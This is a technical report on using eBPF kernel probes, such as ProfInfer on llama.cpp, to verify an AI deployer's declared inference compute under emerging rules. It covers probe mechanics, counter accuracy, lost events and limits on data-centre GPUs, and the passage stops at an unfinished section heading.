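# Verifying declared AI compute use with eBPF probes, and what control of the host kernel undermines

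## Declared compute use and what checking it requires

eBPF is a facility of the Linux operating system that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the system, which controls memory, processes and devices. An engineer attaches such a program to an event, for example a call to a particular function, and the program makes a time-stamped record whenever the event occurs. The software under observation needs no change to its source code. Since 2025 engineers have used eBPF to profile large language models as they generate text. The resulting records, or traces, show which parts of the software ran, in what order and for how long.

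An organisation that runs a trained model to serve users (the deployer) may have to state how much computing it did. An outside party (the verifier) might want the same kind of record to check this declaration. How far can the verifier rely on eBPF traces?

If the deployer cooperates, eBPF probes can document in fine detail what it ran. But if the deployer is also the host operator, it controls the machine's operating system, so it can alter the software that the probes run in and that their records pass through. A trace from such a machine is not enough on its own to show whether the declaration is true or false. Even a gap in the trace may mean only that a full buffer dropped some events.

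### Inference and what a deployer can say about it

Training produces a model, and running the trained model is called inference. The software that runs it, such as llama.cpp or vLLM, is called an inference engine. The engine loads the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) into memory, takes in requests and returns output. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

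The engine handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together and stores intermediate results for later use. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each new token because it depends on the tokens before it. Prefill usually keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but decode often leaves many of them idle while the chip reads parameters from memory, so engines try to decode many users' requests in one batch. The amount of arithmetic the same chip does in an hour can therefore vary widely.

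The unit for that arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. FLOPs here means the total number of operations, not the number per second. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs around 140 billion FLOPs per token.

A deployer could declare tokens served, chip-hours or total FLOPs. Tokens are the easiest to count, but the count means little unless the deployer also says which model served them, because a token from a large model can take a hundred times as much compute as one from a small model. Chip-hours measure how long the hardware was occupied, but not how heavily it was used. Total FLOPs is the closest to the measure used in regulators' thresholds, but the deployer usually has to calculate it from the other figures.

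Commercial providers already produce part of this material for every request. When a customer's program calls a model over the internet, the reply usually includes a record of how many input and output tokens were used. The record often has separate counts for input that the provider had already processed and stored, and for reasoning that the model generated before its answer. Providers bill from these counts, so customers have some reason to check them, but they cannot recount reasoning tokens that the provider hides.

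The sum of such records would give a deployer's paid traffic in tokens. The records would not cover what the deployer ran for itself, such as internal agents or the generation of training data, and they do not identify the chips used. The deployer's own software also writes them, so for a verifier they are part of the declaration rather than an independent check on it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a paper on arms control, gives the fullest account of what a declaration might contain. It examines how one party could confirm that another keeps to rules that states might agree on for large-scale AI. Organisations that own or use large amounts of AI compute, including cloud providers, would declare the clusters they own and how they use them. The recipient could be a government body or a third party, on the model of the International Atomic Energy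 Agency.

Besides a FLOP total, these declarations would include model weights, training and usage data, training code and, where a checking method needs them, intermediate results and information on hardware utilisation. Because weights and algorithms are an AI company's most valuable property, Baker and colleagues want the declarations to pass through technology that lets the verifier test them without being able to copy them.

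### What the law asks

No such regime exists, and existing compute thresholds concern training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs poses systemic risk, and places extra obligations on its provider. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the Act with two other regimes that, like the Act, do not address inference: US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, and the United Kingdom's emerging, non-statutory code.

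Ansari thinks the silence matters because a deployer can make a model more capable after training, by sampling many answers or letting it reason for longer. On this argument, a system that would need 10^26 training FLOPs to answer in a single pass might need only 10^24 if it uses more compute at inference. The figures are illustrative, but it is hard to dispute that inference compute can replace some training compute, and a rule that counts only training FLOPs would miss this.

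The EU partly addresses inference compute through the AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models. Signatories can use the *Model Documentation Form* to compile the technical information that Article 53 of the Act requires, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its online edition of the Code. The form has an entry for the computation used for inference, in FLOPs, to at least two significant figures.

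The form's inference entry asks for a benchmark. The provider picks a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and describes the hardware it used to measure or estimate the compute required. The form therefore gives roughly the compute per token, without the number of tokens served. For training, it asks for total FLOPs and chip-days. The AI Office and national authorities see the inference figure only if the AI Office requests it. The provider who fills in the form may not be the deployer, since other companies can serve a model whose weights are public.

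Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the EU, compare two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters. They discuss how an authority might verify declared training runs and find undeclared ones. Among other things, they suggest checking whether the two estimates agree. That idea is not specific to training, but, as Ansari notes, their framework covers only training and leaves enforcement for inference as an open problem.

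The United States has reached the deployment stage differently, through export control. For years, American rules restricted shipping advanced chips to China but not renting them out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in a third country could therefore rent a Chinese company the same chips that an exporter would have needed a licence to send it.

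Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. The rule also applies to a data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Its stated concern is computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, which includes inference.

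The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), in a single data centre or across several that operate as a linked whole. A chip's TPP is its peak rate of operations multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s, if "aggregate" means a simple sum.

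The compute capacity that a data centre supplies now has legal consequences. A customer with access to 1,000 H100s counts the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so a trace of executed work would not show whether the data centre meets the legal threshold. To determine that, an inspector needs to know who had access to which chips.

Traces would be more directly relevant to the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. The same racks can run a recommender or a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption is making a claim about what its chips were doing.

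Before the rule appeared, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observed that limits on remote access move export controls from blocking individual shipments towards managing how companies accumulate and use compute over time. A shipment is a single event that customs papers can record, whereas use continues for years and can change within hours.

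Another part of the rule already makes an exemption conditional on reporting. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, and US-headquartered companies are exempt only if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The bureau is taking comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already supplied these companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. As of 5 December 2026, that deadline was 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may respond by training at home and running inference abroad. If so, these overseas data centres will increasingly run inference, for which no FLOP threshold exists.

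### Accurate declarations and complete ones

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier checking a declaration must confirm both that the declared uses of compute comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The first condition can fail if the deployer lies about what it did or admits to something forbidden, and the second if it hides work on chips the verifier knows about or on chips it doesn't. The table lists the four resulting subgoals, and its last column applies them to eBPF traces.

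| Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | What the verifier must establish | What a trace could contribute, if genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The deployer did the declared work as declared | A good deal: a record of what ran on the declared machines |
| 1.B | The declared work has the properties the rules require | Little: a trace does not test what a model is capable of |
| 2.A | Known clusters did no large-scale undeclared work | Something, if probes cover every machine all the time |
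| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Nothing: such clusters carry no probes |

A hypothetical case shows how the subgoals fit together. A deployer has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. It declares inference work that used 500,000 of them and supplies matching traces. If the traces are genuine, the verifier knows what the chips did during those 500,000 chip-hours but knows nothing about the other 220,000. The chips may have been idle, under repair, or running a model the deployer wanted to hide, and the traces of the declared work would look the same in each case.

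In compute accounting, the verifier checks that the declared workloads add up to nearly all the compute that the known chips delivered, leaving little for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues prefer to count compute because the alternatives are harder to track. Electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little physical space that they are easy to hide.

The method makes accuracy and completeness depend on each other. A deployer could hide 200,000 chip-hours of work by declaring 700,000 chip-hours of harmless inference when it ran only 500,000, and the total would still add up. Completeness is therefore only as good as the check that the declared work took place and used as many chip-hours as the deployer says. A deployer with something to hide will pick the subgoal where detection is least likely, and in Baker and colleagues' analysis the whole regime is roughly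 as strong as its weakest check.

The framework is designed for activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, and its designers accept that smaller violations may fall within the margin of error. The American threshold, at about 760 H100s, is below that range, so methods that suit a treaty on frontier models could be too coarse for an export inspector.

Ansari treats monitoring, verification and enforcement as separate functions, and the first two remain distinct even for the subgoal that traces suit best. Monitoring produces an account of what happened, and verification establishes whether that account is true. To do this, the verifier needs a reason to believe the record that doesn't depend on the deployer's word.

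Engineers built the eBPF tools for monitoring and debugging, such as finding out why a server is slow or where a program stalls. A machine's owner has no reason to falsify the data when looking for a fault, so engineers can reasonably assume that the kernel gives a profiler accurate information. A verifier can't assume this, at least when the deployer runs the kernel, because the deployer may have a reason to falsify the data. Ansari rates none of twenty inference-stage mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer.

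## How eBPF probes attach to a running inference engine

ProfInfer (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a profiler that records the steps llama.cpp goes through to generate each token. It is meant to help developers find bottlenecks when language models run on phones and other small devices. A verifier might care about it because its traces contain the type and dimensions of the matrix multiplications that take up nearly all of a model's running time.

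### Loading a program into the kernel

An eBPF tool includes a small program, usually written in C, that runs inside the kernel. An ordinary program, called the collector, loads the kernel program and saves what it records.

Zou and colleagues' conference slides show how an eBPF program is loaded. The compiler Clang translates the C source into instructions for a simple virtual processor. The collector passes these instructions to the kernel through a system call, the standard way for an ordinary program to request something from the kernel. The kernel runs the eBPF program check, and if the program passes, a second compiler inside the kernel turns it into machine code for the real processor.

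The check is strict because a bug inside the kernel can crash the whole machine. Kariuki, Martin and Fetzer (2026) summarise the rules in *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments*. The program must be certain to end, so the kernel restricts recursion and loops and sets a limit of one million instructions. The program also can't read arbitrary memory directly and has to call the kernel's helper functions instead. If an address is invalid, the helper returns an error and the machine keeps running.

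These checks don't test whether the program's output is accurate, so a program that reads the wrong field and reports a matrix at twice its real size would still pass.

### Placing the breakpoint

Once the eBPF program is in the kernel, the collector has to attach it to an event. For a function in an ordinary program, the collector uses a uprobe, which runs the eBPF program whenever a thread calls that function. A uretprobe runs it when the function returns.

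Dronamraju's *Uprobe-tracer*, the kernel's documentation for the feature, defines a uprobe's address as a file path and an offset, the distance in bytes from the start of the file to the chosen instruction. In one of its examples, the function `zfree` is 0x46420 bytes into the file of the zsh command shell. Users of this interface must work out the offset themselves, but libraries such as BCC and libbpf, both of which ProfInfer uses, can look it up from the function's name if the file still contains its table of names.

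The kernel then searches for processes that have this file in memory. According to Kariuki and colleagues, it saves a copy of the instruction at the chosen address and overwrites the original with a breakpoint, an instruction that makes the processor stop and hand control to the kernel. If no process has loaded the file yet, the kernel waits until one does.

When an engine thread reaches the breakpoint, the kernel runs the attached eBPF program, which can read the function's arguments, the clock, and the IDs of the thread and processor core. The kernel then executes the saved instruction, and the thread continues. For a uretprobe, the kernel also replaces the function's return address so that the thread enters the kernel again when the function returns.

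Kariuki and colleagues measured a delay of 394 nanoseconds for a lighter kind of probe that they designed, and found uprobes about 25% slower. A uprobe therefore adds roughly half a microsecond each time it fires.

The kernel finds code through the file it came from, so uprobes miss code that a program generates while running or copies into memory by another route. This is why uprobes never attach inside Intel's SGX enclaves, protected regions of memory that load their code in an unusual way. Uprobes would also miss any routines that an inference engine compiles while running.

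### Maps and buffers

The eBPF program still has to get its data out of the kernel. One way is through maps, tables that both the eBPF program and the collector can read and write. A profiler can use a map to keep running totals or to pass settings from the collector to the probes.

For individual events, the program writes a record to a buffer, which the collector empties as fast as it can. Linux offers two kinds of buffer. The older perf buffer keeps a separate area for each processor core, whereas all cores share the newer ring buffer. *BPF ring buffer*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives two reasons for the newer design: it uses memory more efficiently and keeps events in order even when they happen on different cores.

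### One token through llama.cpp

ProfInfer places probes at several levels of llama.cpp and in the kernel's scheduler, which assigns threads to cores. Every record includes the time, the thread and the core. The table lists what each probe adds to the record.

| Probed function or event | When it occurs | What the probe adds |
|---|---|---|
| `llama_decode` | For the prompt, then for each new token | Batch size |
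| `ggml_backend_graph_compute_async` | For each part of the calculation that runs on one type of processor | Type of processor |
| `ggml_compute_forward` | For each tensor operation, in each CPU thread | Type, name, dimensions, memory addresses, hardware counters |
| `ggml_compute_forward_mul_mat_id` | For each multiplication that uses selected experts | Expert IDs |
| `sched_switch`, `sched_wakeup` | When the kernel switches or wakes a thread | IDs of the threads involved |

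Suppose LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, has processed a prompt and is about to produce the next token. llama.cpp calls `llama_decode`, and the uprobe records the time. When the function returns, the uretprobe records the time again, and the difference is how long the token took. On one test board with two threads, a token took around 120 milliseconds. That time grew by about 4.5 milliseconds over an answer of 450 tokens, mostly because two of the multiplications involve all the earlier tokens and so grow with the text.

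Inside `llama_decode`, the engine passes the arithmetic to GGML, the library llama.cpp runs on. GGML represents the calculation as a graph of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. If some of the model's layers run on a GPU and the rest on the CPU, GGML splits the graph, and the second probe reads a 16-digit identifier that shows which type of processor received each piece.

The third level has the most detail. For every tensor operation, each CPU thread calls `ggml_compute_forward` and passes it a pointer to a `ggml_tensor` structure. The eBPF program follows the pointer and reads fields at fixed offsets from the start of the structure: the dimensions at 16 bytes, the operation type at 80 and the name at 256. A typical record has the name `ffn_out-0` and the type `GGML_OP_MUL_MAT`, which identify the output multiplication of the feed-forward network in the model's first layer.

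Because the probe relies on fixed distances, it would read the wrong bytes if a new version of llama.cpp inserted a field near the top of the structure and moved everything below it. The program check would not catch this, because the read would still be safe. Zou and colleagues used four versions of llama.cpp for the different types of processor, so anyone reusing the probes has to match them to the version in use.

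ProfInfer's analysis software later rebuilds the graph by using the memory addresses to match each operation's inputs with the outputs of earlier operations. An input that matches no earlier output is a constant, usually a matrix of the model's weights. In the graph of LLaMA-3.2-1B's feed-forward network, for example, a list of 2,048 numbers expands to 8,192 and then shrinks back to 2,048.

This gives some evidence of which model ran. Qwen2.5-1.5B has an extra addition after each of three multiplications in its attention block, while LLaMA-3.2-1B has none, and Gemma2-2B has six more operations there than the LLaMA model. A verifier could compare such details with the model named in the declaration. This would not distinguish models that share an architecture but differ in training, because their graphs and dimensions are the same. The trace would also reveal a deployer's secret architecture,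 unless the verifier examined the trace under the kind of protection that Baker and colleagues want for declarations.

Matrix multiplications took more than 97% of the time in both prefill and decode when LLaMA-3.2-1B ran on four CPU threads, so recording only these operations would cover most of what the engine did in those runs. When GGML sends an operation to a GPU, the CPU function may return once the work is queued, in which case its duration doesn't show how long the arithmetic took.

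### Scheduling and experts

Elapsed time can also mislead on the CPU, because it includes any time a thread spends waiting. ProfInfer therefore uses two tracepoints, hooks that kernel developers have built into fixed places in the source code. The tracepoints show whether a thread was running, ready to run or idle. In one experiment, an unrelated task occupied core 6, so the engine's two threads had to share core 7 until the task ended. In another, one thread did most of the work of an activation function, a simple step applied to each number, while the other was idle almost 80% of the time.

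The profiler keeps only the scheduler events that involve the engine's own threads, because recording every scheduler event could slow the machine too much. This filter is sensible for finding a bottleneck, but a verifier looking for undeclared work would want the events it discards.

Mixture-of-experts models need one more probe. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small selector picks a few of them for each token. ProfInfer reads the IDs of the chosen experts from one of the inputs to the multiplication. In Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, each layer has 60 experts and uses four for each token. Even compressed, the model needs 8.9 GB, more than the test board's 8 GB of memory, so the board had to fetch some experts from storage. The multiplication took longer when the chosen experts had not been used recently. The IDs also matter for the compute figure, because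 the 56 experts not chosen for a token do no arithmetic for it.

### Reading the processor's hardware counters

Names and dimensions describe the requested calculation. Hardware counters, which are processor registers that count events such as cycles or cache misses, give some information about how the chip carried it out. Linux provides access to them through its perf events facility. ProfInfer's collector opens a counter for each of the engine's threads. The eBPF program reads the counter when the thread enters `ggml_compute_forward` and again when the thread returns from it. The analysis software then subtracts the first reading from the second and adds up the differences for all threads.

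Zou and colleagues use this to estimate how much data an operation fetches from main memory. A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to the cores. The largest cache on their chip is the level-three (L3) cache. When data is missing from it, the processor refills it with a 64-byte block from memory, so the number of L3 refills times 64 gives the number of bytes read. For example, one of the large feed-forward matrices in LLaMA-3.2-1B holds 2,048 × 8,192 weights, or about 33.6 million bytes at two bytes per weight. If every weight comes from memory exactly once, the refill counts across all threads should total 524,288.

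But memory traffic does not measure arithmetic. When Zou and colleagues switched to BLIS, a library that arranges matrix multiplications to use the caches better, prefill ran twice as fast and memory accesses fell by 75%, although the model and the mathematics were the same. Processor cycles are no better a measure, because in some of the multiplications during decode with four threads, the cores were stalled for more than 80% of their cycles.

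### How accurate the counters are

The 64-byte rule assumes that the counter records every refill once. *ETM2* (Zuepke, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this for the RK3588, the chip in ProfInfer's Orange Pi boards. Its goal is to limit how much memory bandwidth each core can use, which requires reliable counts. The paper reports that no per-core counter on the chip's faster cores tracks last-level cache activity accurately, so two events had to be combined into an estimate.

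In a benchmark with known memory traffic, the estimate was correct for plain writes but twice the true figure for ordinary reads. For prefetches, which bring data into a cache before the program needs it, the estimate was only 6% to 30% of the true figure.

These ratios do not carry over directly to ProfInfer, which uses a different event. Zou and colleagues took that event from *Predictable Memory Bandwidth Regulation for DynamIQ Arm Systems*, which warns that the counters on newer Arm chips need careful characterisation. Decode mostly reads weights in long sequences, which suits prefetching, so the accesses with the largest errors in the benchmark are probably common in inference too.

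Some counters on server processors are also unreliable. In *ARM SVE Unleashed*, Shi, Schieffer and colleagues (2025) checked the counters on Nvidia's Grace, a data-centre CPU, and rejected several as too unstable or inaccurate for their purposes, including one for L3 misses. They preferred a count of retired instructions, which the processor has completed, to counts that include instructions it started speculatively and may have discarded.

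Counts of retired instructions also vary less from run to run. *HPCCFA* (2026) uses counters to check which path a program took. It relies on the fact that the same code always completes the same number of instructions and branches, while its cache hits and misses can differ each time.

Developers of rr, a debugging tool that records a program's run and replays it exactly, were less optimistic. They needed a counter that gave the same count every time a program ran the same way. Most counters vary, according to *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016), and the team found only one satisfactory counter on Intel's Core processors of the time. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) gives a reason. Hardware interrupts can come at any moment, and when the processor returns from one, it overcounts by adding a branch that the interrupted program never executed.

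A stray branch matters to rr, which has to find an exact point in a program, but it barely affects a monthly total of computing. For total work, the run-to-run variation in *Crossing the Architectural Barrier* (2018) is a better guide. Most of its scientific workloads varied by less than 1% on average on both Intel and Arm chips. But in one program on an Arm chip, misses in the smallest cache varied by as much as 57%, because they were so rare that a small disturbance changed the count a lot.

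Errors like those Zuepke and colleagues found are more serious, since averaging over many runs doesn't remove them. They are also hard to detect from outside. *Fight Hardware with Hardware* (2024) compared counters with a software simulation of the cache and found that the two differed widely on misses in the smallest cache. It attributes the gap to the simulation, which cannot reproduce details that chip makers don't disclose. So an outside party may have no exact reference for testing a cache counter.

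A processor can also count only a few events at once. The cores in both Grace and the RK3588 can count six. If a tool asks for more, Linux makes the events take turns and estimates the counts it missed, which is called multiplexing. This reduces accuracy, so *SAHM* (2025) measured only the seven events that its processor could count together. ProfInfer's published list has five events, one of which the kernel counts in software, so it does not need multiplexing. A rented virtual machine may have no counters at all. The rr team found in 2017 that most cloud providers did not offer them, partly because they can leak information between customers.

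### What the probes cost

Zou and colleagues evaluated ProfInfer on two Orange Pi models and a RUBIK Pi 3, all small Arm boards. They published the results twice, with different overhead figures. The table shows both sets as percentage reductions in decoding speed.

| Configuration | Preprint, January 2026 | Conference version, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All features on | 4.0% | 3.67% ± 1.21 |
| Lightest version with tensor-operation probes | 1.7% | 1.19% ± 0.18 |
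| Token and graph probes only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Events lost | No figure | About 0.4% to 0.6% when recording tensor structure |

Zou and colleagues' preprint gives no margins of error. With the ring buffer and hardware counters on, decoding slowed by 3.1% when ProfInfer also recorded the tensors' structure and by 3.3% when it did not. Recording more should not reduce the slowdown, so the difference is probably noise. For the conference version, the team ran three models five times in each configuration, with answers of 50, 100 and 200 tokens, and the slowdowns came out in the expected order. The margins of error are still too wide for the smaller differences between settings to mean much. The lightest version also ran on a different board and operating system from the others.

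The probes on tensor operations add much more overhead than the rest, partly because they fire so often. LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 layers with about 30 operations in each. With four threads, and a probe at both entry and return, a single token triggers nearly 4,000 probe hits. At half a microsecond each, they take about 2 milliseconds of processor time, spread over four cores, for a token that takes just over 100 milliseconds. That is about 0.5% of each core's time, close to the 0.4% to 0.7% that the team measured for the probes themselves. The rest of the slowdown may come from passing and saving the records, which competes with decode for memory bandwidth.

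The conference version also compares ProfInfer with the profiler built into ONNX Runtime, a general-purpose engine. On models compressed to four bits per weight, ProfInfer slowed decoding by 3.6%, while the ONNX profiler slowed it by 8.9%. ProfInfer slowed the compressed models by a slightly larger percentage than the uncompressed ones, because the compressed models ran faster but produced as many records per token.

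It is hard to say what this implies for a data centre. A server generates tokens much faster than an Orange Pi, so it would produce the records for each pass through the model in much less time. But a server also batches requests, so a single pass produces tokens for many users with no more calls to `llama_decode` than for one. Storage may be the larger burden. ProfInfer wrote 0.784 to 2.16 MB of trace per second. At that rate, one small board running all day would produce roughly 70 to 190 GB.

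### Records that go missing

Most of the lost events in the conference version come from the collector falling behind. If the probes produce records faster than the collector can process them, the ring buffer fills up. According to Linux kernel documentation, the attempt to reserve space in the buffer then fails, and the engine carries on without waiting, leaving no record of that event.

Nakryiko, who designed the ring buffer, wrote in a 2020 message to the kernel's mailing list, *Re: Some -serious- BPF-related litmus tests*, that every eBPF application in production has to cope with lost data because it "could and does happen". The amount lost depends on the load. In *Diagnosing applications' I/O behavior through system call observability* (2023), an eBPF tool tracing a busy database lost about 19 million of 549 million system calls, or 3.5%, even with 256 MiB of buffer for each core.

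Dropped records can go unnoticed, depending on the buffer and the tool. The perf buffer is supposed to report how many records it dropped. ProfInfer can use either buffer, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the ring buffer is more efficient "at the cost of unreported missing events". With the ring buffer, a gap in the trace looks the same as a period in which nothing happened.

ProfInfer does not report dropped records, which is a design choice rather than a limit of eBPF. *BPF ring buffer*, an article on Nakryiko's website, explains that an eBPF program can tell immediately when it fails to reserve space in the buffer. The program can then add one to a total in a map. *uringscope* (2026), a tracer for disk and network operations, reports its drops this way. It also has a mode that keeps only totals in maps and sends no individual records, because a fast disk can generate two million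 events per second. Totals might be enough for compute accounting, but the verifier would have no sequence of operations to examine.

The perf buffer can also lose records without reporting the loss. *Perf buffer lost events not reaching callback* (Strahilevitz) describes cases in which the kernel refused a record because the buffer was full, but the function that reports losses never ran. The team noticed only because it had added its own counter. When several types of event share a buffer, a single loss count does not show which type was lost. For this reason, *Add a new read format to get a number of lost samples* (Kim, 2022) changed the kernel's perf system to count losses separately for each event.

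*WOOTdroid* (2026) treats lost events as a matter of correctness in security auditing, because one missing network connection can hide where a suspicious file went. Compute accounting tolerates random loss better, since losing 0.5% of records at random would barely change a monthly total. But buffers overflow when the machine is busiest, so the losses are unlikely to be random, and without a count of lost records the verifier can't put an upper limit on what is missing.

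A lost record can also cause nearby records to be misinterpreted. ProfInfer's published method for rebuilding the graph reads the records two at a time and assumes that each pair is the start and end of one operation. If one record is missing, the method could match a start with the wrong end.

Because the model's structure does not change, Zou and colleagues suggest recording it separately on a lightly loaded machine, using few threads and the perf buffer, and repeating the run until no data is lost. This is reasonable for developers, but a verifier who wants to know what a machine did in the past cannot repeat that run.

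ProfInfer also leaves some events out on purpose. Its collector monitors decoding speed and can switch off some of the probes through a map if the speed falls below a set level, such as five tokens per second, to protect the user from a slow response. The trace may therefore contain less detail when something else is competing for the processor, which is when a verifier would most want it. An engineer can leave the feature off, and Zou and colleagues kept all types of tensor operation on for their overhead tests, but a verifier would need to know which settings applied and when they changed.

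### What "non-intrusive" means

Zou and colleagues call ProfInfer non-intrusive because nobody has to edit or recompile llama.cpp to use it. This helps a verifier because a deployer could add probes to the engine it already runs. The probes still change the running program by writing breakpoints into its code in memory, and they slow it down.

The host kernel must support uprobes before eBPF probes can be attached to a running inference engine. Installing them also normally requires root access, which gives administrative control over the whole machine. A verifier without root access depends on the host operator to install the probes, keep them running and hand over the trace.

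The probes also require detailed knowledge of the engine. Zou and colleagues had to read llama.cpp's source to find the right functions, which they describe as far from trivial. They expect moving ProfInfer to another engine to take only modest effort, because standard tools can list an engine's function calls and data structures. They name suitable functions in MNN-LLM, an engine for mobile devices, but report no traces from it. The tracing scripts would have to change, but the analysis scripts could be reused if the trace format stayed the same. vLLM would probably be harder because much of it is in Python, and a uprobe attaches to compiled code.

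All the engines in these examples are open source. A deployer with a private engine may have removed the function names from the compiled file and may update the engine every week. The verifier would then need the deployer to say which functions to probe and how to read their arguments, and would have to check this information again after each update.

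## What can be observed when the model runs on data-centre GPUs

When llama.cpp runs on a CPU, the function that ProfInfer probes does the arithmetic itself, so the time from its start to its return is how long the arithmetic took. In a data centre, most of the arithmetic happens on GPUs, which have their own memory and run their own programs. Engineers call these programs GPU kernels, but the term used here is GPU routines, to avoid confusion with the host kernel.

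The host, the CPU side of the machine, starts a GPU routine by calling a library. For Nvidia chips, the library is part of CUDA, the company's software for programming its GPUs. The call queues the routine and usually returns before the GPU starts it. The inference engine can then queue more routines, and it waits only when it needs a result, such as the next token. A uprobe on the library call therefore records a request for arithmetic and how long the request took to queue, but not how long the GPU took to run it.

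*Neutrino* (Huang and Wu, 2025) explains that a GPU routine appears to the host operating system as one indivisible step, because the GPU's own hardware and firmware manage the routine while it runs. An eBPF program also can't read memory that only a third-party device driver manages, according to Kariuki and colleagues. ProfInfer's method of reading the processor's counters before and after each operation has no direct equivalent for a GPU.

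### Probes on CUDA calls

At the FOSDEM conference in 2025, three engineers from the monitoring company Grafana presented experimental uprobes for Beyla, the company's eBPF monitoring tool (Agarwal, Tuduri and Grcevski, 2025, *Auto-instrumentation for GPU performance using eBPF*). The probes attach to three CUDA functions, so the host can still record calls to them.

| CUDA function | What the uprobe records | What remains unknown |
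|---|---|---|
| `cudaLaunchKernel` | Which routine the engine requested, and the number and grouping of its threads | How long it ran and how much arithmetic it did |
| `cudaMalloc` | How many bytes of GPU memory the engine requested | What the engine stores there |
| `cudaMemcpyAsync` | Size and direction of a copy between host and GPU | The content, and when the copy finished |

The probe can also save the chain of function calls that led to each launch. In the speakers' examples, the chains included the names of functions from vLLM and from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

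Memory requests can help to rule out a model. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 GB for its weights alone. If the engine requested only 20 GB across all its GPUs, it wasn't running that model in that form. A large request is weaker evidence that a large model was running, because vLLM normally reserves most of a GPU's memory at the start, whatever the size of the model.

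A launch record is harder to interpret because it shows how many threads were launched but not how much work each one did. If it shows 1,024 groups of 256 threads, each thread might multiply two numbers and stop, or repeat a loop thousands of times. The probe also receives a pointer to the routine's arguments, which may include the dimensions of a matrix, but every routine arranges its arguments differently, so the verifier would need to know each routine's layout to use them.

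Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives no execution times and has no access to hardware measurements such as temperature or the utilisation of the GPU's processing units. Adding a probe on the calls in which the engine waits for the GPU could give an upper bound on the execution time, since the queued work has to finish before the wait ends. But the GPU may have been idle for part of that time.

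Engines also bundle their launches, so the host records fewer of them. With CUDA Graphs, an engine records a series of launches once and then replays it with a single call. *StriaTrace* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing inference at Alibaba, notes that vLLM relies heavily on this feature. A probe on `cudaLaunchKernel` alone would miss the replays. Slides by Grcevski (2025) suggest going further and merging many routines into one "megakernel" to save launches and copies. In the extreme case, a host probe would record one launch for an entire pass through the model. Deployers have good performance reasons to combine work this way, so a sparse host trace is not a sign that they are hiding something.

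Engineers can switch eBPF probes on or off while the GPU application is running, according to *Auto-Instrumentation for GPU Performance using eBPF* (Grcevski, 2025). An inspector could therefore start recording without interrupting the service, if the host operator agreed.

eBPF probes can also attach to the Nvidia driver inside the host kernel, which requires no knowledge of the engine. Gogela (2025), in *Fingeprinting GPU workloads with eBPF*, used the order, frequency and timing of driver calls to distinguish training, inference and cryptocurrency mining. The talk's abstract reports "high accuracy" but gives no figure. Such a fingerprint could help confirm the type of work a deployer declares, but it would not measure the amount.

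### Traffic between GPUs

Large models often run across several GPUs or machines, so a complete trace must also include the traffic between them. eInfer (Chu and colleagues, 2025) applies eBPF to distributed inference. Zou and colleagues cite it among earlier eBPF tools for deep learning and consider these tools' records largely disconnected from the steps of a language model's execution.

On newer systems, some network traffic bypasses the host's software. A GPU routine can prepare a network message in GPU memory and signal the network card directly, so the host makes no function call that a uprobe could catch. Within the routine, the signal looks like any other write to memory.

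*SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) describes a tool that records these messages without changing the application. The tool substitutes a page of host memory for the page the GPU uses to signal the network card. A CPU thread watches the substitute page, records each signal and passes it on to the card. Baydamirli and Unat traced a mixture-of-experts model and found that traffic between machines was uneven by a factor of 2.13, which existing profilers had not shown.

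SigmaTrace intercepts library calls instead of using eBPF. Its host-side tracing slowed a standard exchange of data among 128 GPUs by 1.3%. That figure excludes the overhead of redirecting the GPU's signals.

### Probes inside the GPU routine

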